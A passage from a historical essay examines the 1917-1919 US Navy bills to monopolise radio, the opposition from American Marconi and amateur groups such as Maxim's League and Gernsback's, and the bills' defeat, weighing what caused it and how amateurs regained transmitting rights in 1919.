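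Griggs said the company did not run its coastal stations mainly for the fees on messages, and he doubted that the Navy could supply the parts, repairs and operators that came with a lease. This was probably his best answer in 1917, but it was no longer persuasive by December 1918, because the company had sold the stations.

### Foreign ownership

The danger of foreign control was the best-supported part of Daniels's case. Besides Sayville, a German company had owned a high-power station at Tuckerton, New Jersey. American Marconi presented itself as an American company but was a subsidiary of British Marconi. During the war, the Shipping Board asked it for an affidavit that US citizens owned more than half its stock, and it could not provide one. British Marconi had also tried in 1915 to buy exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful continuous-wave transmitter made by General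 Electric. The deal would have put the best American long-distance equipment in British hands.

Griggs asked what harm could come from having Marconi as vice-president or having British and Italian stockholders, when the company had to obey American law. He also warned that if the United States shut out companies with British stockholders, the British might refuse to renew Western Union's right to land its cable in Great Britain when it expired in two or three years.

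Neither answer solves the problem. American law could punish a company after it had passed information to a foreign government, but by then the damage might be done. A better reply was to limit foreign stockholders and officers, as the clause Griggs was attacking did. That would have dealt with foreign control directly and left radio in private hands. Naval officers themselves accepted this in 1919, when they helped General Electric create an American company to take over American Marconi's business.

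### Censorship

In his annual report for 1916 Daniels wrote that no censorship of radio could be "absolutely effective outside of complete government operation and control". He had been trying to censor private stations since August 1914. The Navy put censors in the foreign-controlled long-distance stations. At Sayville an ensign had to approve each outgoing message, and a naval operator then listened to its transmission. Charles Apgar's recordings reportedly showed that the German operators still got secret messages through, by adding extra dots or sending at an unusual speed. Daniels had a point, because a censor who reads the text can miss a signal hidden in how it is sent.

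He already had the means to deal with it, however. While the country was still neutral, the Navy took over Tuckerton in September 1914 and later Sayville. It also closed American Marconi's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, for almost four months, after the station passed on a British cruiser's order for provisions and newspapers while the censor was away. The company sued, but the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction. These cases weaken Daniels's claim that he needed ownership in peacetime, because the government acted against each station without owning it.

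Griggs offered a compromise in January 1917. The government could take over the company's stations in war or great emergency, and every operator on American soil could be sworn into the reserve in advance. Daniels would have replied that an emergency is recognised too late. That is a fair objection to relying on takeovers alone, but it is weaker if the operators are already under military obligation.

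Government operation would not have settled what to censor, either. In October 1916 a German submarine sank six ships off Nantucket, and the *New York Herald*'s radio station warned other ships about it. The Navy called the warning unneutral because a British cruiser could have used it to find the submarine, and installed censors at the station. The *New York Times* pointed out that silence would have helped the Germans just as surely.

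By December 1918 the censorship argument had begun to work against Daniels. Nally and Griggs told the committee that a Navy monopoly would mean permanent censorship of commercial and newspaper messages. They had no proof that the Navy intended this, but wartime censorship had become unpopular, and Daniels himself had said that government operation made censorship effective. He also wanted the system to spread "the American viewpoint" abroad, as the Navy had done by transmitting Wilson's speeches, so newspapers had reason to worry about depending on the Navy for foreign news.

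### The Navy's wartime record

Daniels could cite the Navy's achievements. It had brought nearly all American radio outside the Army under one organisation, standardised the equipment and kept up communication with Europe. It had also suspended the patent disputes that held the industry back. The government told manufacturers to use the best components, whoever owned the patents, and protected them from infringement claims. Douglas credits this arrangement with rapid improvements in continuous-wave equipment, including more sensitive and durable vacuum tubes.

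The Navy also saw this success as a step towards a monopoly. Daniels wrote in 1918 that the Navy's strong position in commercial radio "presages the way for making this service entirely governmental".

The engineers replied that the Navy had organised inventions from elsewhere. Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor who headed the Institute of Radio Engineers, had argued in 1916 that peacetime regulation could reduce the incentive to invent, as he believed it had in several European countries' government-owned systems. *The Wireless Age* reported a similar fear at the November meeting, that government competition or confiscation would destroy the market for private inventions.

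The history of the Navy's best transmitter supports them, because private companies started the work and government demand then sped it up. American Marconi began negotiating with General Electric for the Alexanderson alternator in 1915 and had a 50-kilowatt machine in place at its New Brunswick, New Jersey, station by March 1917, before the Navy took over. The Navy pressed for a more powerful one, and the 200-kilowatt alternator that General Electric installed in September 1918 became the centre of American communication with Europe.

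Frederick Phelan of Montclair, New Jersey, the only witness to speak for the bill on the last day of the 1918 hearings, took the opposite view of invention. He said government ownership would encourage inventors and treat them more fairly, according to the newspaper report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill* (1918), which calls him a student of electro-physics. The patent arrangement gives his claim some support, because it let manufacturers combine inventions that rival owners had kept apart. But the arrangement depended on a wartime guarantee against lawsuits, which the government could give without owning any stations.

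## What did the amateurs do about each bill?

Amateurs never took a common position on Navy control. The League supported the first of the three bills, negotiated an exemption from the second and organised letters against the third, while other amateur groups opposed all three. Most amateurs mainly wanted to keep their own stations, and the groups disagreed about how much a Navy monopoly threatened those stations.

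### Why the League supported the 1917 Alexander bill

The House committee opened its hearings on 11 January 1917 with witnesses in favour of the bill. Opponents began testifying a week later. American Marconi led them, joined by radio engineers and every amateur association except the League. Howeth writes that the League, led by Maxim, "vigorously supported the measure", which surprised the other associations. Their surprise is understandable, since the bill would have widened the government's powers to refuse licences and close stations.

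In his footnotes, Howeth cites *The Wireless Age* as his source, a magazine that was hardly neutral given its ties to American Marconi. Howeth gives no reason for the League's support, and ARRL leaves the bill out of its account of early 1917.

The League's magazine supports Howeth's account, though, and suggests a motive. The February issue of *QST* (1917) reported that Maxim had been working on interference for some months and was waiting for a date to appear before the authorities in Washington. The editors understood that the new law might control interference better, and added, "It cannot be any worse than it is at the present time." They seem to have written this in the first days of January, before the hearings began, because on another page they were still looking forward to the transcontinental relay of 4 January.

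Most of the interference that troubled the League came from other amateurs. Its best operators were trying to send messages over hundreds of miles, and one badly adjusted spark coil nearby could stop them. J. O. Smith, the League's superintendent for New York and Connecticut, reported that the government's second radio district had more than 1,000 licensed stations. Most were within fifty miles of the centre of New York City, and operators there could not work long distances satisfactorily until after midnight. Hebert complained that somebody in his area had been holding down his key for whole evenings. League members were looking for the culprit and meant to make an example of him.

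The 1912 Act already limited the broad signals that caused most of the trouble, but the editors complained that nobody enforced it. The nearest radio inspector might be several hundred miles from an offender and never hear him, and League members hesitated to report a fellow amateur. The editors liked a suggestion that the government appoint the owners of the best stations as deputy inspectors. They also suggested that idle chatter might count as unlawful interference with interstate traffic if it drowned out a relay message from the next state, though they admitted that the chatterers could call relaying unnecessary too.

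Some members wanted the law to openly favour relay stations. A. L. Groves, a Virginian who owned only a receiver, proposed in the March issue that selected relay stations get the 425-metre wavelength for three hours each evening, while everyone who wanted to chat stayed at 200 metres. M. B. West, who a month later became the government's radio censor in Buffalo, preferred voluntary rules. He warned that the government would regulate amateurs if they did not regulate themselves, and that they might not like the result.

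The Alexander bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce judge a station's apparatus in advance and, under section 17, set the limit on decrement (how quickly each burst of a spark signal died away) himself. American Marconi objected to both powers, but a frustrated relay operator surrounded by spark coils may well have welcomed them. Licensing would have stayed with the Department of Commerce, which already worked with the League. According to ARRL, Maxim had also helped the authorities by testifying as an expert witness for the government in 1916, when it was prosecuting violations of the radio law.

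Fear probably mattered as well. *QST* wrote that its editors had just seen in Washington how officials felt, and that if amateurs forced the government to act, it would do so with "a very heavy hand". It gave the example of a League station in Houston whose owner had probably done nothing wrong but could not renew his licence because the War Department had banned amateur licences in southern Texas. Maxim tried to help him and failed. The official who replied was sympathetic to the League but hoped that amateurs everywhere would learn from the case. By supporting stricter regulation, Maxim could show officials that his members were different from the amateurs who caused trouble.

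The League also had less reason than its rivals to defend the companies, because no company sponsored it. In February *QST* asked whether amateurs' inventions might one day alter "the existing patent monopoly" in wireless manufacturing.

Maxim was taking a risk, because an official with the power to shut down spark coils could also refuse licences to relay stations. *QST* was counting on what it called the government's "policy of paternal encouragement". Three months later the Navy closed the League's best stations along with the rest.

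By March the bill had stalled, and *QST* (1917) did not mention it in that month's editorials. The editors hoped instead to convince the authorities that organised amateurs would help the military in wartime. Edgar Felix, who ran the League's new Department of Defence, told members they would soon relay coded test messages for the government. He believed the results would decide whether the League's stations could stay open if war came.

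### An exemption from the Padgett bill

Officials were already closing amateur stations when Padgett introduced his bill in April 1917. ARRL recalls that most amateurs disliked the bill in principle, although none dared say when they would be able to operate again. Charles Stewart testified against it for the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania and several other clubs. The National Amateur Wireless Association attacked it in *The Wireless Age*.

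Maxim went to Washington and negotiated with the bill's sponsors, who agreed to exempt amateur stations "if and when they should be permitted to reopen". The exemption did not change the Navy's plans for the companies. The Navy also gave up nothing while the war lasted, since no amateur could legally send or listen.

The Navy had good reason to accommodate Maxim that April, because it needed 500 radio operators at once. Lieutenant McCandlish of the New York Navy Yard had asked to see Maxim as soon as possible, and Maxim and Hebert went there the next day. McCandlish gave the League ten days to find the men and asked whether the Navy could convert the equipment of the better amateur stations to military use. The League sent out a last call through the stations that were still working and met the deadline, according to ARRL. Its resolution on hunting for secret stations, which *QST* (1917)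 published in May, also put "its services and all its resources at the disposal" of the government.

ARRL does not say that this help won the exemption, so the link is only an inference. But naval officers who were asking Maxim for 500 men had little reason to quarrel with him over stations they had already shut down.

ARRL treats the exemption as proof that officials accepted the League as the amateurs' representative. The sponsors did deal with Maxim, but he was also the easiest to satisfy, because he asked for less than Stewart or the National Amateur Wireless Association did. The exemption was lost when the bill died in committee, so the League had no guarantee when Alexander introduced his next bill.

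### The blue cards

A newspaper dispatch of 25 November 1918, *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, announced that hearings would begin on 12 December. It described a plan for the government to buy and run all shore stations "used for commercial purposes", so an amateur who read it could have thought the bill didn't affect him.

The League's board met five days later at the Engineers' Club in New York, apparently for the first time since April 1917, and authorised Maxim to attend the hearings. Without *QST* or its relay network, the League had few ways to rally amateurs, many of whom were still in the military.

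The League therefore asked their families for help. It sent a blue card, addressed to "any member of the family of" the amateur, to the home of everyone who had held an amateur licence when the war began. Relatives wrote to Congress on behalf of men who were still away. ARRL says some of the letters came from mothers whose sons had died in the war and who wanted other women's sons to keep the hobby.

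ARRL reports that thousands of letters reached Congress but gives no exact count. Its account comes from *Two Hundred Meters and Down*, a history of amateur radio that Clinton DeSoto wrote for the League in 1936. The claim is possible but implies a very high response. The country had 6,089 licensed amateur transmitters in 1917, so if each family wrote once, even 2,000 letters would mean that about one card in three produced a letter. But families could have written to their two senators as well as their representative, and some letters probably came from people who had never received a card.

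Continelli writes in *The Wayback Machine*, a popular history, that Maxim and the other board members paid for the cards themselves. That is plausible. Mailing a card to each licensed station would have cost about $122 at the wartime postcard rate of two cents, not counting printing. The League reported a balance of $33 two months later, and in March 1919 eleven of its leaders paid for a small issue of *QST* with their own money.

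Continelli is less reliable on other points. He says 80 per cent of amateurs were still overseas, which would be nearly 4,900 of the 6,089 station owners. By ARRL's estimate, only 3,500 to 4,000 amateurs served, and many of them never left the United States. He also describes the campaign as a fight against the Poindexter bill, which ARRL dates to after July 1919.

The method suited the League, which had almost nothing left. It decided to write to everyone licensed at the start of the war, which suggests that it used the Department of Commerce's published lists of licensed amateurs and their addresses, as the Navy had in 1917. The lists were nineteen months old, but even if an amateur was at sea or in France, his parents probably still lived at the listed address.

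Many amateurs were boys under 21, who could not vote. Their fathers could, and so could their mothers in the states that had given women the vote. Anyone could write to a congressman without a station, a League membership or any knowledge of radio. The League, which had mainly relayed messages by radio before the war, ran its most important campaign entirely by post.

Maxim's reputation must have helped. He was an adult with a well-known name in an organisation full of teenagers, and his father, Sir Hiram Maxim, had invented the Maxim machine gun. The younger Maxim had dealt with officials in Washington since 1914 and had offered the League's services to the War and Navy Departments in 1915. Families who had never heard of the Alexander bill might have trusted him when he told them it was dangerous.

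The amateurs' war service gave the families a strong argument. After the war the Secretary of Commerce said that officers in France had praised the "skill, ingenuity and versatility" of the amateurs who had volunteered. Tuska, who trained operators for the Army's air service, found that an amateur could be ready in as little as 100 hours, while a beginner needed fifteen or sixteen weeks. Edwin Armstrong, the president of the Radio Club of America, had run the Signal Corps' radio laboratory in Paris. There he invented the superheterodyne receiver, which converts every incoming signal to one fixed frequency before amplifying it, a principle most later radios used.

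These examples come from the League's history, which was written to celebrate amateurs. The Navy had trained most of its operators itself, but it had also asked the League for men in 1917, so it could not easily tell Congress that amateurs were merely a nuisance.

### Gernsback's campaign

Gernsback fought the bill separately. In *Amateur Radio Restored*, Gernsback (1919) wrote that the Radio League of America alerted every member in December 1918. Unlike the American Radio Relay League, he also still had a magazine in print, *The Electrical Experimenter*. He headed his January editorial "Prussianizing the American Ether", and the February issue carried a cartoon of Alexander in a Prussian uniform. MDWiki reproduces the cartoon with a caption that wrongly calls Alexander the Secretary of Commerce, but he was then still chairman of the House committee.

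Americans had just finished a war against Germany, so this was a harsh attack. Daniels had used German-owned stations as a reason for Navy control, and Gernsback turned that argument against him by presenting Navy control itself as the German way of doing things. The cartoon can't have had much effect on the committee, though, because the committee tabled the bill in mid-January.

That June, Gernsback described the campaign as a second war that had been "as short as it was decisive". In 1917, Maxim and the League had asked for an exception for amateurs. Gernsback went well beyond that and defended the "freedom of the ether" as a right that the Navy was trying to take away.

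Yet he admitted in the same article that before the war amateurs had quarrelled and sworn on the air, and that many had annoyed government and commercial operators. He thought it "not surprising" that the government had tried to restrict them. He wanted clubs to appoint experienced amateurs to listen for offenders, warn them once and then report them to the radio inspector. Magazines would publish the offenders' names. *QST* had favoured a similar scheme, using deputy inspectors, in 1917. Both men evidently thought that badly behaved amateurs were a political danger to the others.

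The two campaigns do not seem to have been coordinated. Relations between the two sides had been bad since at least July 1916, when *QST* (1916) published its correspondence with *The Electrical Experimenter* about an advertisement that Gernsback's magazine had refused. In April 1917, *The Washington's Birthday Relay, and the Q. R. M. League of America* (Kirwan, 1917) answered criticism from *QST*, and its title made fun of the League, since QRM is operators' code for interference. ARRL's account of the winter of 1918 does not mention Gernsback's campaign, and Gernsback's does not mention the blue cards, so each gives the impression that its own side did the work.

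Competition may have helped the amateurs. The League's managers had wanted to advertise in *The Electrical Experimenter* because they believed some amateurs had never heard of the League or its magazine, *QST*. If they were right, Gernsback could reach people whom Maxim could not, including beginners who had only a receiver. The League's list included licensed amateurs who had never joined Gernsback's association. Nobody recorded which campaign prompted which letters, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

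### What the amateurs told the committee

Maxim attended the December hearings and submitted a brief against the bill. ARRL, judging its own president's work, calls the brief "detailed and highly effective" but does not summarise his arguments.

Several clubs sent their own representatives. Charles Stewart appeared again for the Pennsylvania association and others, Francis Hamilton for the Hoosier Radio Club, and a Mr Densham for the South Jersey Radio Association. The Baltimore Radio Association also came to oppose the bill. Its members had driven inspectors around the city in 1917 to seal stations, but they had accepted the closure as a wartime duty and opposed making it permanent.

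The youngest witness was thirteen-year-old Joseph Heinrich of Washington, who made what ARRL describes as a fervent plea for the bill's defeat. His appearance was good publicity, but it also fairly represented the people the bill affected, since many amateurs were schoolboys.

These clubs had come independently. In March 1917 *QST* estimated that the country had hundreds of unconnected radio clubs, and asked their secretaries to send in their details so that the League could bring them together. The closure came the next month, so the League had no federation of clubs to command in 1918, but the committee heard from amateurs in several states who were speaking for themselves.

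The Radio Club of America was prepared to compromise. Paul Godley, a radio engineer who had designed a well-known receiver for amateurs, spoke for the club on 19 December, the last day of the hearings. He opposed the bill, but *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill* reports that if the committee passed it anyway, his club wanted the government to license amateurs to send as well as receive, and to let them put their stations anywhere except within five miles of a naval station.

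Godley's proposal conceded more than it appears to. The 1912 Act let an amateur within five nautical miles of a naval station transmit with half a kilowatt, while his proposal would have excluded amateur stations from that area completely. His club drew its members from the New York area, where the Navy had a station at its Brooklyn yard, so some of them would probably have lost their transmitters. The club was apparently willing to accept this in return for a guarantee that amateur radio would survive elsewhere.

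### The Todd amendment

During the hearings, the Navy's director of communications, David Todd, also offered an amendment intended to win over the amateurs. Howeth says it did so "to a large extent", but he does not give its terms or name anyone who accepted it.

Amateurs' main complaint was that they would lose their stations, so Todd must have offered some assurance that they could operate under a Navy monopoly, though the details are less certain. Godley insisted that amateurs be allowed to send as well as receive, and to choose their location, which suggests that the club feared a licence that allowed only listening or confined amateurs to certain areas. That fear may have been a response to Todd's offer or to the original bill.

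Howeth's claim that the amendment largely satisfied the amateurs is also hard to confirm. It did not satisfy everyone. Howeth himself writes that American Marconi and what he calls the National Wireless Association, probably the National Amateur Wireless Association, continued their opposition unchanged. Godley was still asking for guarantees on the last day, and Gernsback was still attacking Alexander in his February issue. ARRL does not mention the amendment.

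Of the main groups, the League had the most reason to accept it. It had supported the 1917 Alexander bill despite the threat to private companies, and that April it had been content to let the Navy take over everyone else's radio as long as amateurs were exempt. The League opposed the 1918 bill, but there is no sign that it had changed its mind about Navy ownership. The simplest explanation is that the new bill threatened amateur stations, which the earlier exemption no longer protected. If Todd's amendment restored that protection, it gave the League most of what it had wanted from Padgett.

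The families may have asked for more than the League needed. Continelli says the blue cards carried an appeal to write for the bill's defeat, and families who did so were opposing even a version that spared amateurs. Once their letters arrived, Todd could not withdraw them by making a private bargain with Maxim.

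## What defeated the 1918 bill, and how much did the amateurs matter?

On 16 January 1919 the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries tabled the 1918 Alexander bill, setting it aside indefinitely. According to Howeth, the vote was unanimous and the committee never reconsidered. The bill failed even though the President had endorsed it and the committee's own chairman had introduced it.

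Historians disagree about what defeated the bill. In its book, ARRL credits the letters from amateurs and their families, and calls the League's blue-card appeal "the most effective gesture amateur radio had ever undertaken". The book repeats DeSoto's 1936 history on this point, so the two are not independent sources. Gernsback also credited the amateurs, in an article that ended by inviting readers to join his own association.

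Howeth gives most of the credit to American Marconi and to the congressional elections of November 1918. Douglas thinks Congress was rejecting government ownership in general and Daniels in particular. Winkler (2008), in *Nexus*, a history of American strategic communications in the First World War, emphasises congressmen's anger that Daniels had bought radio companies' assets without congressional approval. Winkler mentions the amateurs' testimony as something that further discredited Daniels.

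Several of these explanations could be true at once. One way to judge how much the amateurs mattered is to ask whether the committee would have tabled the bill without them.

### Daniels before the committee

Daniels testified on 12 December, the first day of the hearings, and met what Douglas calls "an atmosphere of antagonism". He praised the Navy's foresight in buying the Federal Telegraph and American Marconi stations, and asked for a law to make the Navy's control of wireless permanent.

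George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania Republican, reminded Daniels that the committee had already refused to bring out a bill for such purchases. Edmonds said Daniels had then used government money to take over the commercial systems anyway, "without the consent of Congress". William Greene, a Massachusetts Republican, also criticized Daniels.

ARRL presents Edmonds and Greene as allies of the amateurs, who spoke against military control "on the floor and in the locker rooms". They may well have sympathised with amateurs. But the complaint Howeth quotes from Edmonds was about Congress's control of spending, and he could have made it even if there had been no amateurs. That complaint also helps to explain why the vote was unanimous, since a Democrat who favoured public ownership could still resent a secretary who had ignored the committee's refusal.

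The attacks grew stronger after the bill failed. Frederick Rowe of New York, another member of the committee, wanted the House to instruct the Attorney General to force the Navy to sell the stations back. Two weeks after the vote, James Mann, the Republican leader in the House, said that Daniels had violated the law and "ought to be impeached". A week later, Congress amended the naval appropriations bill to stop Daniels from spending any of the money on radio systems. The House also cut more than $4 million from another naval spending bill, according to Rosen's *The Modern Stentors* (1980), a history of early broadcasting and the federal government.

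These attacks came too late to have caused the tabling, but they are good evidence of what had angered congressmen. All of them concerned the purchases rather than amateurs. The anger had limits, since Congress never made the Navy sell, and in 1920 the government still owned most of the coastal stations.

The bill also depended heavily on Daniels, because his own officers disagreed about it. According to Rosen, Captain William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper wanted the Navy to dominate coastal radio but thought a complete monopoly unrealistic. Hooper expected private companies to develop long-distance radio faster and to compete better abroad. David Todd, who offered the Navy's amendment at the hearings, supported government ownership, but the main reason he gave was that "The Secretary is a strong believer in it."

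Other departments were also divided. William Redfield, the Secretary of Commerce, backed the Navy, although his department had already lost its radio work because of the war. Postmaster General Albert Burleson also wanted a government monopoly, but under the Post Office. Few officials besides Daniels were fully committed to a Navy monopoly, so the bill had little other support once congressmen turned against him.

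### The elections and the old Congress

The Democrats lost both houses of Congress in the elections of November 1918. Howeth writes that with the Republicans in control, ideas of government ownership were "but little short of utopian". His chronology is misleading, because the Republicans had not yet taken control when the committee voted.

The committee that tabled the bill in January 1919 belonged to the old Congress, for which the House of Representatives (1919) issued its final calendar on 4 March. The new House first met on 19 May, four months after the vote (Congressional Record, 1919). A Democrat still chaired the committee when it voted, and its Democrats voted with the Republicans.

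The elections could still have influenced them. Any bill that had not passed both houses by 4 March would lapse, and its supporters would have to start again in a Republican Congress. On 16 January Alexander had 47 days to get a disputed bill through his committee, the House and the Senate. If he thought that was impossible, he lost little by agreeing to table it.

Daniels wrote to both houses again in July 1919, after a new Congress had convened. The Congressional Record describes the problems he raised as "so acute as to demand action". He recommended a Navy monopoly of ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio. These were commercial services that amateurs did not provide, so the plan threatened amateurs less directly than the 1918 bill had, but Congress still took no action on it.

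The Republicans accepted some government radio services, although Congress would not let the Navy exclude competitors. In June 1920 Congress allowed naval stations to carry private commercial messages for two years where no company provided an adequate service. It extended the permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

Howeth is therefore right that the elections made a monopoly unlikely after 1918, but they explain the January vote only indirectly. The elections left Alexander very little time and no hope of a friendlier Congress later.

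### American Marconi's opposition

American Marconi had far more money and much more at stake than the amateurs. Griggs and Nally told the committee on 17 December that the company was "unalterably opposed" to the bill. Griggs told the press he doubted it would get out of committee.

He may have been bluffing, but he turned out to be right, and he said it only seventeen days after the League's board met to plan its opposition. Daniels had run into trouble earlier, on the first day of the hearings. Few of the letters prompted by the League's cards can have reached Congress by then, because the cards first had to reach families all over the country.

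The company's arguments suited the politics of that winter. It warned of permanent censorship when many people resented Burleson's wartime censorship, which Douglas describes as capricious and heavy-handed. Its 23,000 stockholders, several times the number of licensed amateur stations, could also write to Congress. Winkler adds that Nally angrily recounted the troubles of Pan-American Wireless, a venture involving American Marconi and Federal Telegraph.

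Howeth's claim that American Marconi led the opposition is plausible, but he cites no source for his account of the December hearings. He was also a retired naval officer who saw the company as a means of British control, so he had reason to attribute the Navy's defeat to its influence. A congressman who disliked the company's British ownership could still have voted to table the bill because he objected to government ownership or to Daniels.

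American Marconi's campaign is also hard to separate from the amateurs'. Howeth says the company had help from an association, probably the National Amateur Wireless Association, that had "organized powerful support". If so, some amateurs protested through an organisation that served the company's interests.

Congress refused to give radio to the Navy when it tabled the bill, but this did not save American Marconi. The company resumed talks with General Electric in February 1919 about buying the Alexanderson alternator, but the new Radio Corporation of America took over its business before the end of the year.

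### Telephones, telegraphs and railways

One way to test how much the amateurs mattered is to compare wireless with other industries the government took over during the war. The telephone companies and the railways had no hobbyist movement to defend them, yet the government returned both to private hands.

| Industry | Government took control | Returned to private owners | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
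| Railways | December 1917 | 1 March 1920 | Large increases in freight charges and fares |
| Telephones and telegraphs | July 1918 | 31 July 1919 | Long-distance telephone rates up 20 per cent; a new connection charge |
| Radio | April 1917 | 1 March 1920, except for stations the Navy had bought | Censorship; purchases without Congress's approval |

The government raised telephone rates soon after it took over the Bell system, although prewar advocates of nationalisation had expected government control to reduce them. It also introduced a connection charge for new subscribers, which local regulators had repeatedly refused to let the Bell companies impose. Douglas reports that the system still ran a deficit of more than $13 million, of which the Treasury repaid $9 million.

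William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, ran the railways for the government. He gave workers a large pay rise and paid for it by charging customers more, raising freight rates by about a quarter in June 1918. Douglas says the results disillusioned even progressive leaders who had hoped government control would be a great reform.

She argues that Daniels misjudged the mood because he thought only about radio, where the Navy had done well, while Congress and the public were judging government control of private industry as a whole. Hooper, who knew the Navy's side firsthand, came to a similar conclusion. Without mentioning amateurs, he wrote that the radio bill had failed because "sentiment is thoroughly against government ownership".

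Some of Douglas's evidence comes from after the vote. She quotes *The Independent*, a magazine, which expected people to reject Daniels's request because of their experience with government-run telephones and telegraphs. The magazine makes the connection she argues for, but it was commenting on his proposals of July 1919. The Bell deficit kept growing after January, so the committee could not have known the final figure, but the higher railway rates had already been in force for seven months.

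On 23 January, a week after the radio bill died, the House Committee on the Post Office and Post Roads opened five days of hearings on these industries, which it published as *Government control of the telegraph and telephone systems* (1919).

The comparison is imperfect because the telephone companies and railways had rich and powerful owners who wanted their property back. Congress also faced a somewhat different choice about radio, since the government was only borrowing the telephones and railways, whereas the Navy already owned most coastal stations and wanted to buy the rest. And the committee tabled the radio bill before the government had returned either industry, so it was not following a precedent.

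Public opinion was also less uniform than Douglas suggests. In February 1919 citizens of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, petitioned for national ownership of the railways (Congressional Record). That November people in Gladstone, North Dakota, petitioned Congress for the Plumb plan, a scheme for public ownership and democratic control. In January 1920 citizens of Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, asked for two more years of government control (Congressional Record, 1920), but Congress returned the railways despite these petitions.

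Even with these limits, the comparison considerably weakens the League's claim, because the same Congress and its successor also turned against government control of industries in which amateurs had no part. The radio bill would probably have failed even without the amateurs' opposition, especially since Daniels had given the committee its own reason to object.

### Did the letters change any votes?

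The best argument that the letters mattered is that few other people were paying attention to the bill. Douglas found that only *Scientific American* printed an editorial about the 1917 proposal, and that magazines ignored the 1918 bill altogether. Many congressmen had probably never heard from a voter about radio. If even a fraction of the thousands of letters ARRL describes arrived, they could have made up most of the mail some members received on the subject, and nearly all of it would have opposed the bill.

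The timing also allowed the letters some influence on the final decision, although they came too late to explain Daniels's hostile reception on 12 December. The committee finished its hearings on 19 December and postponed its decision until after the Christmas recess, according to *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*. Families therefore had four more weeks to write, and their letters could have given a member with doubts about the bill a popular reason to oppose it.

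That is an argument about what could have happened. Better evidence would be a statement by a former supporter of the bill that letters had changed his mind. Congressmen did sometimes talk about their mail. In January 1927, when broadcasting stations were interfering with one another, Senator Walsh of Massachusetts told the Senate that his daily mail was "being amazingly inflated by complaints" about radio, according to the Congressional Record (1927). Congress passed a new radio law the next month. Walsh's remark shows that the letters reached him and that he took them seriously, but not that they changed his vote.

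ARRL, Howeth and Douglas quote no similar remark from the winter of 1918. Douglas says the amateurs "deluged congressmen with letters", but she does not say what effect the letters had, and none of the three sources names a member of Congress whose vote the letters changed.

A count of the letters would be of limited help in judging their influence. The committee's vote was unanimous, so a historian cannot check whether members who received more letters were more likely to oppose the bill. A record of each member's opinion before the letters arrived and again in January would help more. The committee's printed hearings, *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918), end on 19 December, so they cannot show whether opinions changed over Christmas, but members' private papers might.

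Alexander is the only member whose position clearly changed. He introduced the bill, but if the vote was unanimous, he agreed to table it in January. None of the three histories gives his reasons. He may have been responding to letters, his colleagues' anger, or the limited time left in the session.

The amateurs' earlier experience also suggests that letters had limited effect. Early in 1912 they wrote to Washington to oppose another of Alexander's bills. *Modern Electrics*, Gernsback's magazine at the time, reported "a great number of protesting letters" and called the first results encouraging. Congress still passed the Radio Act that August, with its 200-metre limit.

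The League may not deserve all the credit for the different result in 1919, because the politics had also changed since 1912. No national body of that kind had organised the letters in 1912, but Congress was already considering how to regulate radio when the *Titanic* sank that April, and the disaster created strong public pressure for a law. By the end of 1918, many voters and congressmen wanted less government control.

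The amateurs protested in both years, so their protests alone cannot explain why one bill became law and the other did not. The political mood probably mattered more. The amateurs' letters may have affected how a bill treated them more than whether it passed.

### The monopoly's defeat and the survival of amateur radio

The amateurs probably had more influence on the survival of amateur radio than on the defeat of the monopoly. The Navy could have monopolized commercial radio without the government abolishing amateur stations, as the exemption from the Padgett bill had shown.

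The Todd amendment is the strongest evidence that the amateurs had political influence. Todd had no reason to offer it unless he thought their opposition could hurt the bill. ARRL can only infer the letters' effect from the committee's decision, but the Navy visibly changed its position in response to the amateurs. Todd offered the amendment during the hearings, so he was probably reacting to the amateurs' testimony and the first letters.

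The committee tabled the bill despite the concession. If Howeth is right that the concession largely satisfied the amateurs, most of them had by then lost their main reason to oppose the bill, which would be strong evidence that other objections defeated the monopoly. If most amateurs remained opposed, their letters could still have contributed. In either case, American Marconi still opposed the bill, and the committee was still angry about the purchases.

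The amateurs benefited from the bill's defeat, whoever caused it. Even under an amended monopoly, they would have shared the air with a single powerful operator, the Navy, which had complained about them since 1906, and they would have had to trust it to keep tolerating them. Because the bill failed, the Radio Act of 1912 remained the law, and the Department of Commerce would license amateurs again once peace returned.

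The war had not legally ended by January 1919, however. The wartime closure rested on the President's emergency powers, which the committee's vote did not affect. Amateurs still could not send or even listen, and Daniels's department kept the power to lift the ban.

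## How did amateurs get back on the air in 1919, and what had they won?

The Navy lifted its ban in two stages, nearly six months apart. On 12 April 1919 it announced that amateurs could listen again from 15 April. Continelli dates this first stage to the announcement rather than to the day it took effect, which is the date White gives in *Amateur Radio After World War One (1919-1925)*.

The Navy's notice, which Gernsback printed, also lifted restrictions on receivers for schools, radio manufacturers, and jewellers who wanted radio time signals. Nobody could transmit yet, but the Navy promised to allow that "as soon as the President proclaims that a state of peace exists", and the June issue of *QST* (1919) reported the promise as good news.

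### The League buys its magazine

That June issue was the first full-sized *QST* since September 1917. On 29 March the League's leaders had met in New York and decided to buy the magazine from Tuska, open an office and hire a paid secretary. They estimated the cost at $7,500, including $4,700 to buy *QST* and settle its old printing bills.

The League's treasury was almost empty, so it borrowed the money from its members by selling two-year bonds at 5 per cent interest. In August *QST* (1919) was still urging readers to buy, and stressed that a bond was a loan, not a donation. By October the League had stopped advertising the bonds. It had sold fewer than it hoped, but it had enough money to run the magazine.

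The League now owned its main means of reaching members, which it had lacked when it sent out the blue cards. It still needed income. Many members had not paid their two-dollar dues, and Kenneth Warner, the new secretary and editor, depended on advertising from equipment makers. Rebuilding the relay lines was slow. A radio inspector told a meeting of New England amateurs that about 1,100 of the 2,400 in his district had been in the services, and many of the League's relay operators there had not come home by August.

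### The postponement of 1 August

In July, Navy officials said unofficially that the transmitting ban would end on 1 August. The League held back its August issue to carry the news. It had already written the announcement when it learned that Daniels had refused to approve the order. Amateurs would have to wait until the President proclaimed peace.

This was the condition the Navy had set in April, but its officials had evidently been ready to drop it. *QST* pointed out that a proclamation of peace would end the Navy's wartime authority anyway, so the Navy was refusing to lift the ban "until they can no longer prevent it". Nobody knew when peace would be proclaimed. The Senate had not ratified the peace treaty Wilson signed in June. It voted the treaty down in November, and the United States did not formally end its war with Germany until July 1921. Canada had let its amateurs transmit since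 May.

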